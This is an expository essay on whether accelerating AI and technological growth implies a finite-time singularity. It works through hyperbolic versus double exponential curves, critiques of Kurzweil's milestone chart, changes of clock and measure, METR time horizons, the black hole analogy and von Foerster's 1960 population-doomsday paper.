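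Ord concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singular date. He gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate continues to rise by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This curve is finite at every date, though the first three months may look like hyperbolic growth.

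Measuring r does not avoid the problem, because over a short stretch any smooth curve behaves as if r were constant. On the double exponential curve, that value is 1 + 1/log(A), which is always above 1. If an observer on this curve measures r and the growth rate correctly but assumes that r will stay constant, the formula for the time left always gives 1/k, which is about 72 years in the example that starts at 2. The predicted singular date is therefore always near and never comes, as in Kelly's argument, even though growth is speeding up.

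The two kinds of growth are hard to tell apart in practice, as records of hyperinflation show. In July 1945 a US dollar cost about 100 Hungarian pengő, and a year later it cost about 6 × 10²⁴. *The mechanism of double exponential growth in hyper-inflation* (Mizuno, Takayasu and Takayasu) fits double exponential curves to this episode and six others. In its model, the doubling time of prices shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero.

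In *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou re-examined the same seven episodes using equations with a singular date. For Hungary, they calculated that date as 3 September 1946. The government had already introduced a new currency in July, so the inflation ended before the two models would have differed noticeably. Sornette and colleagues write that the two kinds of curve are practically indistinguishable until the time left before the singular date is about as short as the steps in which prices and expectations adjust. If those steps have a fixed length, there can be no true singular date, because only finitely many steps fit into any period. The same reasoning applies to AI if its generation time, the time needed to build each successor, cannot shrink towards zero.

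Sornette and colleagues found a precise singular date only for the two most extreme cases of inflation, Hungary and Germany. When they refitted the equations to the second half of each record, Bolivia's date moved by a few years and Peru's by a few months. For Brazil, Israel and Nicaragua, the equations gave dates between 2020 and 2080, decades after the inflation had ended, and the researchers rejected these dates as unrealistic.

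Johansen and Sornette met a related difficulty when they fitted singular curves, which reach infinity at a finite date, to records of stock prices, economic output and world population. Many different versions of the curve fitted almost equally well, with errors that differed by only a few percent. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a hyperbola to world population in 1960.

Ord counts a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for a singular date, and recommends checking whether r is changing. It stays constant on a hyperbolic curve but falls towards 1 on a double exponential curve. In the second case, r falls only from about 1.14 to 1.07 while the quantity grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so an observer would have to measure r to within a few hundredths to notice the change.

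## Do charts of historical milestones show change converging on a date?

The best-known picture in the debate, a chart of milestones that Kurzweil calls "Countdown to Singularity", measures the pace of history by the time between great events. It plots the time from each event to the next against the event's age, with both axes logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first cells with a nucleus, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

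### What the straight line means

A 45-degree line on these axes means that the gap between each event and the next is a fixed fraction of the earlier event's age, about half in Kurzweil's chart. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next event came two billion years later. The personal computer was about 29 years old when Kurzweil's book came out in 2005, and the web came 14 years after the personal computer, if the web dates from 1990.

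When every gap is half the age, each event is half as old as the one before. An event 1,000 years ago is followed by others 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and so on. The gaps add up to 1,000 years, so infinitely many events fall just before the present. The frequency of events varies inversely with the time left before the present, so this is hyperbolic growth whose singular date is the present. The same happens if each gap is any other fixed fraction of the age. Whoever draws the chart therefore sets the date of convergence by choosing the year from which ages are counted.

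Kelly calls the growth in this chart exponential and says that such axes turn exponential growth into a straight line. They don't. As Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, points out, an exponential bends when both axes are logarithmic. Suppose that the frequency of great events doubles every 1,000 years and that they now come ten years apart:

| Age of event (years) | Gap on a straight line like Kurzweil's | Gap under exponential growth |
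|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 50 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 320 |

On Kurzweil's axes, the last column forms a curve that is nearly level for the past few centuries and climbs more and more steeply before that. The curve does not converge on any point.

The confusion arises because the gaps shrink by a constant factor from each event to the next, so the pace of change grows exponentially with the number of events but hyperbolically with time in years. Kurzweil also writes that the rate of major technical change is "right now doubling every decade", but his chart shows that it can't always have done so. The gaps a thousand years ago would then have been about 10³⁰ times as long as today's, far longer than the age of the universe.

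### The dispute over extending the line

The line on Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before his book appeared. In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum, in *The Singularity* (2005), extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, and objected only to the chart, which seemed to show the singularity as imminent instead of forty years away.

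Kurzweil answered by email that nobody can validly extend a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes. He repeated this to Kelly in 2006, calling the extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic time axis that counts back from the present can show ten years ago, one year ago and a month ago, but not the future. Kurzweil thinks the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. He says forecasts should use a linear axis for calendar time, as in another of his charts, which shows how long communication technologies took to come into wide use.

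Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum extended the line only through years that had already passed. The pattern failed in those years, because world-changing inventions were not arriving weekly. If Kurzweil's defence is accepted, the chart can still show acceleration, but it can't be used to predict a date. His date of 2045 depends mainly on his forecasts of computing power.

Kelly argued from Drum's drawing that if Benjamin Franklin had made the same chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, because the line is the same everywhere along its length. (Franklin died in 1790, but the argument could use any observer of the time.) That reasoning works for exponential growth, which looks the same from every date, but this line doesn't represent exponential growth. A fixed list of events that converges on 2005 does not also converge on 1800. Franklin's chart would point to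 1800 only if he had chosen different events, with more detail about his own century, so Kelly's example depends on how people select the events.

### The memory explanation

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern and then doubted it. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a paper from around 2006, he takes 2040 as the date of convergence and 80 years as a lifetime. The main chapters in history books then cover events separated by intervals that keep halving. Modern humans leave Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, bow hunting begins at 256, agriculture at 128, and writing at 64. Later events include the early industrial revolution at four lifetimes, the second industrial revolution at two, and the first commercial computers at one. Schmidhuber estimates that the error in each date is not much more than 10%.

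He advised readers to take the list "with a grain of salt". Born in 1963, he wanted to see the convergence himself and might have picked events that fit. He also imagined a historian in 1525 who noticed that Western printing arrived around 1444, the rediscovery of America came 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, that historian would have expected history to converge around 1540.

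Schmidhuber's rival explanation is that individuals and societies give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length the further back they go. For example, events from two to four lifetimes ago get about as much memory as events from one to two lifetimes ago.

This rule alone produces Kurzweil's line. In a world where one important event happens every year, a historian with room for only one event from each doubling of age might keep those from 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago, and so on. The gap after each event is half that event's age, so the chart shows a straight line even though the pace of events has never changed. If the historian had room for three evenly spaced events per doubling, each gap would be about 21% of the event's age, and the line would be lower but just as straight.

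The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) reaches the same result from the way people draw timelines. Anyone who wants to fit both the distant past and recent decades on one line will probably use a logarithmic scale and tend to space events evenly along it. Even spacing means that log t₂ − log t₁ is constant, where t₁ and t₂ are the ages of neighbouring events, so the ratio t₂/t₁ and the gap divided by the age are also constant. The post adds that a writer in 1600 would have listed as many momentous events for the sixteenth century as people now list for the twentieth, whereas a modern writer sums up the sixteenth as "the Reformation". Its author suspects that part of the pattern in historical times reflects real acceleration, as a growing population makes more discoveries.

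The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who compiled most of the data behind Kurzweil's charts, came to share the doubt. In an afterthought to the longer critique in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) accepts that the fading of older events from collective memory "would suffice to explain" the pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook or the internet was.

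### How the view from another date separates the two

If the convergence is real, the dates of the events do not depend on when the observer lives. Suppose great events happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years before a true singular date. The table gives each gap as a share of the event's age, as measured by three observers.

| Event (years before the singular date) | Gap to the next event | Seen 100 years before the date | Seen from the date | Seen 200 years after it |
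|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 56% | 50% | 42% |
| 500 | 250 | 63% | 50% | 36% |
| 250 | 125 | 83% | 50% | 28% |

Only an observer at the singular date finds a constant share and a straight line. For an observer 200 years later, the four events are 1,200, 700, 450 and 325 years old, and the line bends downward. All the later events in the series are slightly more than 200 years old, so the line drops steeply at that age. If memory produces the pattern instead, each observer makes a new list and finds a straight line that converges on their own date.

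The test is much harder to apply before the date, because an observer 100 years early sees a clear bend only in events from the last few centuries. Agriculture began about 11,000 years ago, so moving the singular date by a century changes the time between the two by less than 1%. Nearly all of Kurzweil's line, including the four billion years of biology, is therefore equally straight whether history converges on 2005, 2045 or 2105.

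A proper test would compare lists written in different centuries. If lists from 1525, 1800 and 2000 all converged on the twenty-first century, the convergence would be hard to dismiss as an effect of memory. Kurzweil's lists can't be used for this because, as Schmidhuber notes, the historians behind them are all contemporaries. One comparison suggests that people may merge events as they recede into the past. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 counts printing and the discovery of America as separate turning points, while Modis's list, made around 2000, puts both in a single milestone called the Renaissance. But Modis also groups nuclear energy, the transistor and the structure of DNA together, so he doesn't merge only old events.

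### Where the lists came from

Kurzweil argues that the line does not depend on his choice of events, because fifteen lists from different sources show the same trend. The sources include the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History.

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book, disputes that Kurzweil's fifteen lists of milestones are independent. Modis had gathered fourteen of them for his own articles. He supplied the dates for one, which had come without any, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other twelve lists strongly influenced both those dates and those guesses. The fifteenth list was Modis's average of thirteen of the others. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates, and one of the rest was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

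Modis grouped the 302 events in the lists into 28 clusters that he called canonical milestones. He looked for clusters in time intervals that were equal on a logarithmic scale, so two events fifty years apart are likely to merge if they are ancient and to stay separate if they are recent. The averaging also shifted some dates. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs appears at 55 million years ago, although it struck about 66 million years ago.

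To measure change from the milestones, Modis assumed that they were all equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is then inversely proportional to that time, so a shorter time counts as a bigger change by definition.

### The dates that people have calculated

Korotayev offers the best evidence that the pattern doesn't just reflect one person's choice of milestones. He compares Modis's milestones with a list of "biospheric revolutions" by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. The two men worked at about the same time without knowing of each other, and they shared no sources. Panov used mainly Russian scholarship and listed 20 events, while the version of Modis's list that Korotayev used has 27. Only the origin of life appears on both lists with about the same name and date.

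Korotayev fitted each list with a hyperbola, choosing the singular date that gave the smallest errors. For Modis's list the result was

events per year = 2.054/(2029 − t)

where t is the calendar year. This makes each gap about half the time left. For Panov's list the constant was 1.886 and the date 2027. Both curves had an R², the share of variation in the data that a curve accounts for, of about 0.999. Korotayev had expected the two results to be similar but was astonished by how close they were, and he concludes that a simple law has governed evolution on Earth for four billion years.

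The agreement between Modis and Panov is weak evidence. They used different books, but both were looking back from around the year 2000. If people remember recent events in more detail, two independent lists from the same date should converge on nearly the same point. The high R² is also weak evidence, because it compares the errors with the total spread of the data. The gaps between milestones run from six billion years to 45 years, so a curve can miss many of them by a quarter or more and still have an R² of 0.999.

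Korotayev's equation can also be applied to one milestone at a time. The singular date is then the milestone's date plus 2.054 times the gap that follows:

| Milestone on Modis's list | Approximate date | Years to the next | Implied singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek city-states, Buddha | 440 BC | 997 | about 1610 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | about 2410 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | about 2105 |
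| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | about 2030 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 1900 | 50 | about 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | about 2042 |

Only the last three milestones are recent enough to fix the date to within a few decades, and the dates they imply differ by about forty years. Adding or removing one recent event could move the estimated date considerably.

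The date also depends on the method. According to Korotayev, Panov had already calculated a date of 2004 from his own list, which is 23 years earlier than Korotayev's result. Korotayev also reports that the Russian researcher Sergey Grinchenko had calculated 1981 from another series of milestones.

| Calculation | Events | Date of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Grinchenko | Grinchenko's series | 1981 |
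| Panov | Panov's list | 2004 |
| Modis, exponential in milestone number | Modis's list | about 2022 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 |
| Schmidhuber | Chapters of human history | about 2040 |

Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers point to a turning point near the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that Panov's date was 2004 and that the others Nazaretyan had in mind, including Kurzweil, never calculated a singular date from the curve. Korotayev thinks his own date of 2027 or 2029 marks a turn from acceleration to slowdown, rather than a moment of infinitely fast change, and that the slowdown began some decades earlier.

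Modis expects a slowdown too. In 2012 he fitted two curves to his milestones. The exponential predicted the next ones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with infinite change soon after, but by 2012 he could see no candidate for the 2009 milestone. The second curve traced the slope of an S-shaped curve, a slope that rises to a peak and then falls. It predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after in 2078.

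Modis (2026) has since added a milestone in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. His new list of 14 ends in 2023 with "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", 28 years after the internet. That is 14 years later than the exponential had predicted and 10 years earlier than the S-curve had. He now expects the next milestone around 2050. Korotayev's equation, extended from the internet in 1995, predicts four more milestones by the end of 2026, in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could probably find four, given how much AI has done in those years, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which developments rank with the printing press.

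The dates of older milestones have changed too. On Modis's earlier list, *Homo sapiens* emerged 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. The new list reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. The latest milestone now includes social media, which Modis used in 2012 as an example of how people overrate the importance of the present.

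## Can a change of clock or measure remove the infinite point?

The events on Kurzweil's chart converge on a date if time is measured in years. If time is measured by counting events instead, there is no infinite point, because each event has another after it. A suitable change of clock can remove any singular date in this way, or give an infinite point to growth that never had one.

### Two clocks for one curve

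Take the hyperbola A = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the singular date. Now define a new clock whose reading is

s = −ln(t* − t)

This means that t* − t = e^(−s). Put that into the hyperbola and it becomes

A = C × e^s

This is ordinary exponential growth. As calendar time approaches t*, s rises without limit, so A is finite at every time on the new clock.

The new clock removes the infinite point by running faster and faster. Every doubling of A takes about 0.69 units of s, but in the earlier example with 100 years left, the first doubling takes 50 years and the thirtieth about three seconds. A clock removes a singular date only if it ticks infinitely many times before that date, so switching from years to days or counting from a different starting year would not work.

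For the reverse case, take a quantity that starts at 1 and grows at the constant rate k, so its size is e^(kt). Define a clock with the reading

u = 1 − e^(−kt)

The quantity is then 1/(1 − u), which is infinite at u = 1. This clock keeps slowing relative to the calendar. If the quantity doubles every ten years, u is 0.5 after ten years, 0.75 after twenty and 0.875 after thirty. The clock never reaches 1 on any calendar date, so the quantity always stays finite.

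Any quantity that keeps doubling grows exponentially on a clock that advances one unit per doubling, so it is unsurprising that growth is exponential on some clock. Choosing a particular clock requires an independent reason. The calendar has one, because pendulums, planets and vibrating atoms all keep the same time as each other, regardless of how A changes.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, use a clock that counts ideas. In their model of AI research, ideas arrive at random, each one multiplies the software's capability, and greater capability makes the next idea arrive sooner. On this clock, capability grows at a steady average rate forever. A date for the singularity appears only when they convert ideas into months, and only if the waits between ideas shrink fast enough to add up to a finite time.

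### A clock that somebody lives by

A change of clock matters more if somebody experiences time by the new clock. In the model that Chalmers reports, machines take over the research that doubles their own speed. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the series ends after four years. But the machines think twice as fast after each doubling, so by their own clock every doubling takes two years.

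| Doublings completed | Calendar time left | Time the machines have experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 0 |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 years |
| 10 | about 34 hours | 20 years |
| 20 | about 2 minutes | 40 years |
| 50 | about a ten-millionth of a second | 100 years |

Later writers credit this model to Solomonoff, but Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used different numbers and a different mechanism. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years as long as the research community stays the same size. His equations are

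dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

The size of the research community, including machines, is c, with the human community of computer scientists counted as 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, and R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. In the first equation, spending adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. The constant 0.1733 is ln 2 divided by 4, so x doubles every four years when c is 1.

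For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff put that date 4.62 years away if a year's spending, at the starting price, buys machines equal to the whole human community, 11.11 years away if it buys a tenth of that, and 21.51 years away if it buys a hundredth. He expected that the process could start around 2025, when $100 million would buy 10,000 machines, each with the computing power of a human brain. Spending $10 million a year would then lead to infinity in about eleven years. He did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations", but he predicted that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

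Solomonoff's equations also give steady growth if time is measured by the amount of research done, in years of work by the original human community. On this clock, computing power per dollar doubles every four years for ever. But the clock measures the combined work of a growing number of researchers. The equations do not make any single researcher think faster, so they do not imply that anyone experiences time this way.

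The idea of measuring time by the machines' own experience comes from Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In the opening lines, quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005), Yudkowsky writes that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and then every two "subjective years", changing the unit from calendar time to labour to experience. The essay gave 2021 as the date of the singularity.

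Moravec examined how much the machines have to improve for the calendar to show a singular date. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) writes W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumes at first that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dW/dt = V. The solution is

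V = −1/t

where t is negative before the singular date and zero on it. Moravec notes that around t = −1 this curve might be mistaken for an exponential.

Knowledge still grows steadily and speed still grows exponentially when measured by the machines' own clock, which advances V units for each calendar unit. That clock reads −ln(−t), which is the formula for s with t* set to zero, so it is the same clock that removes the singular date.

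Moravec thought V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised to find that the singular date survived V = W². It disappeared only when he weakened the rule to V = W. If machines do all the research, the two clocks compare as follows:

| Speed gained from knowledge | Growth in speed by the machines' clock | Growth in speed by the calendar |
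|---|---|---|
| V = e^W | Exponential: every doubling takes equally long | Infinite at a finite date |
| V = W² | Slowing: each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last | Infinite at a finite date |
| V = W | Linear: each doubling takes twice as long as the last | Exponential, with no end date |

In the middle row, the machines could reasonably complain that progress is slowing down while people outside watch it run away.

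All these models assume that research keeps pace with the speed of thought. Yudkowsky himself came to doubt this for chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagines giving Intel's engineers much newer or much older computers. He guesses that the doubling time of Moore's law would change from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen or nineteen, because computing power doesn't limit their work. Machines that did the engineering themselves would gain more from faster computers, but they might still have to wait for factories.

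Suppose each doubling also requires a month of factory work that never gets faster. Like any step of fixed length, this work rules out a singular date, and the doublings settle to about one per calendar month. After ten doublings, however, the machines think 1,024 times as fast, so each month of waiting lasts 85 years for them. People outside see fast exponential growth, while progress almost stops by the machines' clock. Li and colleagues prove for their model that any fixed delay in the feedback rules out an infinite point.

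Signals would cause similar waits. Sandberg (2018) points out that communication and sensing already operate at the physical limits of speed. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience that as over eighteen hours.

### What outsiders and insiders can agree on

If the models stayed accurate right up to the infinite point, the machines and the people outside could calculate the same calendar date for it. The machines would never experience that date, because they would first have to live through endless years of their own time.

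This makes the infinity hard to classify. Speed still grows past every finite value on both clocks, but the machines' clock never reaches t*, the date at which the equation fails. People outside would still reach the day after t*, for which the equation has no value.

Endless experience is also no easier to believe in than infinite speed. Vinge (1993) guessed that a "weakly superhuman" mind, one of human quality that runs very fast, would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is about 57,000 years, which is long but finite. He also doubted that speed alone would achieve much, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Solomonoff expected more from making a machine larger instead of merely faster. He argued that the parts of one large mind can share ideas much more fully than separate people can,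 so its scientific output should grow faster than its computing power.

### Measures that keep the infinite point and measures that remove it

People can also change the vertical axis, usually by taking logarithms. Taking logarithms does not remove a singular date because, as Ord explains, if a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, its logarithm does too. But the logarithm may rise very slowly. In the example with 100 years left, the base-10 logarithm is 3 when 36 days remain, 6 when 50 minutes remain and only about 15 when a millionth of a second remains, so a chart of the logarithm would give little warning.

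Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without limit whenever the other does. Either both have a singular date or neither does, but one can grow faster than exponentially while the other does not. For example, the logarithm of a measure that grows double exponentially grows only exponentially.

Chess programs show that the choice of measure can make the same progress look linear or exponential. Researchers usually rate them with Elo scores, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against that opponent grow exponentially, by about 33% a year. Neither description involves an infinite point, and Ord thinks it unclear which is better.

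Measures that are not similar can disagree about the infinity itself. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose that an AI system fails on 10% of its tasks and that this share falls by one percentage point a year:

| Year | Failure rate | Success rate | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 20 |
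| 9 | 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 0% | 100% | infinite |

The last column is an exact hyperbola with a singular date in year 10. But at that date the system has only stopped making mistakes on these tasks, which may be difficult but isn't paradoxical. Its success rate can still be 100% in year 11.

Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity, because it comes from the way people measure something. An essential singularity remains under every reasonable change of measure. The word "reasonable" is needed because the reciprocal, 1/A, always turns an infinite value into zero. Plotted as 1/A, the simplest hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero at t*.

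Taking the reciprocal of a measure removes the infinite point only if the reciprocal can really be zero. The reciprocal of the number of tasks per failure is the failure rate, which can be zero. The reciprocal of computing speed is the time one calculation takes, and a calculation that takes no time is as impossible as infinite speed. Changing the measure therefore does not help with computing speed, and the infinity is a sign that the equation must fail before t*.

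### What an infinite time horizon would mean

The distinction applies to a widely used measure of AI progress, the time horizon estimated by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Ord compares this measure to the mean time between failures.

If an AI system has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, it completes half of all tasks that take people about 69 hours. If the chance is 0.1%, it completes half of those that take about 690 hours. This task length, called the time horizon, approaches infinity as the chance of a mistake approaches zero, but the work done in any one hour hardly changes.

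Ord therefore interprets an infinite time horizon as perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, however long they are. Even this may overstate what an infinite horizon implies, because the definition requires only 50% success. A system that noticed and repaired most of its mistakes might succeed at 70% of tasks at every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, but it would be finite if the evaluators required 80% success.

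Such a system might still be less intelligent than a person in other ways. Ord mentions the ability to keep learning, to learn from few examples and to be creative, none of which the test measures. Other systems might also solve much harder computer problems with much less computing power. Since the time horizon measures duration instead of speed, Ord doubts that a longer one would make each generation of AI much quicker to build. An infinite time horizon would be a real achievement, but it wouldn't require anything in the world to become infinite.

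Ord extends the argument to narrow kinds of progress in general. Much recent AI progress has relied on training with tasks whose answers a computer can check. If computational efficiency went to infinity but some fields still had no good way to check answers, AI might stop improving in those fields. A broad measure of ability could then stay finite when the narrow measure became infinite.

### The comparison with a black hole

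In 1983, Vinge first compared the singularity to the centre of a black hole. Many of his readers, including Kurzweil, prefer to compare it to the event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light escapes. *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction posted on the forum LessWrong, credits Vinge's 1993 essay with the idea of an "event horizon" beyond which people cannot model the future. In 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, began *The Gentle Singularity* by claiming that "we are past the event horizon".

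A black hole's horizon is very different from its centre. If one observer falls in with a watch while another stays far away, the distant observer sees the watch tick more and more slowly as its light reddens and fades. By that observer's own clock, the watch never reaches the horizon.

An observer falling into a black hole reaches the horizon in a finite time by their own watch. If the black hole is very large, like the one at the centre of the Milky Way, they would feel nothing unusual there. Once inside, they could not get out or send a message out, and they would reach the centre within about a minute. According to general relativity, the forces that stretch and squeeze a falling body grow without limit at the centre.

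As Ord recounts, Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had an infinity at the horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates. As a falling watch nears the horizon, the time on a distant clock rises like −ln of the time left on the watch before it crosses. This is the same kind of change as the one from t to s. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the black hole's centre.

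The comparison with AI therefore reverses the observers' roles. When someone falls into a black hole, their own clock reaches the critical moment, but a distant observer's clock never does. In the models of accelerating machines, the insiders' clock is the one that never reaches it.

Kurzweil is consistent when he compares the singularity to a black hole's horizon, because he does not believe that anything becomes infinite. He correctly says that the horizon is difficult to see past because gravity stops information from getting out, but he is wrong that high density is also a reason. The space at a horizon can be almost empty, and a black hole with the mass of a billion suns has a lower average density than water.

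The comparison also works badly for prediction. Physicists can calculate a good deal about what happens inside a black hole, even though they can't observe it from outside. People can't work out beforehand what lies beyond Vinge's wall, but anyone still alive afterwards can observe it.

Altman writes that progress is "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and that "from a relativistic perspective, the singularity happens bit by bit". This resembles the experience of an observer falling into a black hole, who notices nothing at the horizon. It also makes his opening claim, that humanity has crossed an event horizon, hard to check. An event horizon's position depends on everything that will ever fall in, because which light escapes depends on the whole future. Saying that humanity has crossed one therefore means predicting that nothing will later stop or reverse the process.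 Altman's evidence is that the hardest scientific insights are already behind us and that AI now speeds up AI research. Those are reasons to expect rapid progress, but rapid progress could still be stopped or reversed.

### Does the limit of prediction recede?

A falling observer and a distant one can agree on where a black hole's horizon is, but forecasters at different dates may not agree on when prediction fails. Suppose each forecaster can foresee the world until technology is eight times as powerful as in their own time, which is three doublings ahead. The table applies this rule to two earlier curves, an exponential that doubles every 50 years and a hyperbola with its singular date in year 100.

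| Forecaster's year | Limit of prediction on the exponential | Limit of prediction on the hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | year 150 | year 87.5 |
| 50 | year 200 | year 93.75 |
| 90 | year 240 | year 98.75 |

If growth is exponential, the limit of prediction is always 150 years away, so its date moves one year later every year. If growth is hyperbolic, the date also moves later but never passes year 100, so each new forecaster is closer to the limit than the last. If prediction fails only when machines overtake people, the limit depends on the level machines have reached, and its date does not move.

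Vinge described science-fiction writers who found that the point beyond which they could not foresee the future was getting closer. By 1993, even interplanetary empires seemed to lie beyond it. Vinge recalled that in the mid-1960s he could easily find ideas that would take decades to become familiar, but by 1993 the delay seemed more like eighteen months. He conceded that he might be losing his imagination with age. The writers' experience fits the hyperbola better than the exponential, but it may also reflect what they had learned about computers, even if the pace of technology had not changed.

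Vinge knew that the date of a prediction can also keep moving later. He cited the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising machine intelligence within thirty years. To avoid this "relative-time ambiguity", Vinge gave his own forecast in calendar years, and the period it covers ends four years from now.

The rule of three doublings also assumes that forecasters never improve. Solomonoff expected intelligent machines to supply better models and more computing power, which would let forecasters predict further ahead. These improvements could not remove every obstacle, because a public forecast can change what people do. Solomonoff pointed out that if publishing a forecast always leads people to act in ways that make it wrong, there may be no correct forecast to publish.

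The limit may also depend on where the forecaster lives. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter expects people outside a fast virtual society to lose the ability to understand its affairs. In *Hutter on Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that something similar has happened before, when change was faster inside farming societies than among the foragers around them, and later faster inside industrial cities than among farmers.

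Even forecasters who know the right equation may not become more certain of the date, relative to the time left, as it approaches. In the random model of Li and colleagues, the uncertainty about the remaining time shrinks only in proportion to that time. With their illustrative growth exponent and starting pace, and if each improvement doubles capability, their formulas give an expected wait of about 19 months, with a standard deviation of about 7. When improvements arrive ten times as fast, the expected wait is 1.9 months and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so the uncertainty is still 37% of the wait. If each improvement adds only 10% to capability, the uncertainty is about 14% of the wait, however close the date is.

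## What happened to the date on which population was to become infinite?

In November 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* by Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They wrote that the human population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The date has now passed, and the population in the autumn of 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to United Nations figures reported by DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

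### The equation

Many models of animal populations assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so each fly leaves fewer offspring as the bottle fills, and the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for animals that cannot communicate well, but people can communicate and so form coalitions. A large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature, so a bigger population should be better at removing dangers and improving living conditions, and its growth rate should be higher.

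They expressed this as

growth rate = a × N^(1/m)

where N is the number of people and a and m are constants. This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^m

where K is another constant and t* is the singular date. The researchers collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and looked for the values of t*, K and m that gave the smallest squared errors. The result was

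N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a margin of 5.5 years either way on the date. Because m is almost exactly 1, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

Kurzweil's chart of milestones converges on whatever year its maker counts ages from. Von Foerster and colleagues also used two logarithmic axes, one for population and one for the time left until t*, the date on which population was to become infinite. But they had to find t* from the data. The population estimates fall on a straight line only if t* is right.

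The exact day was a joke. The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but two decimal places of a year are too coarse to distinguish 13 November from the days on either side. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the margin of 5.5 years makes it meaningless to name a single day.

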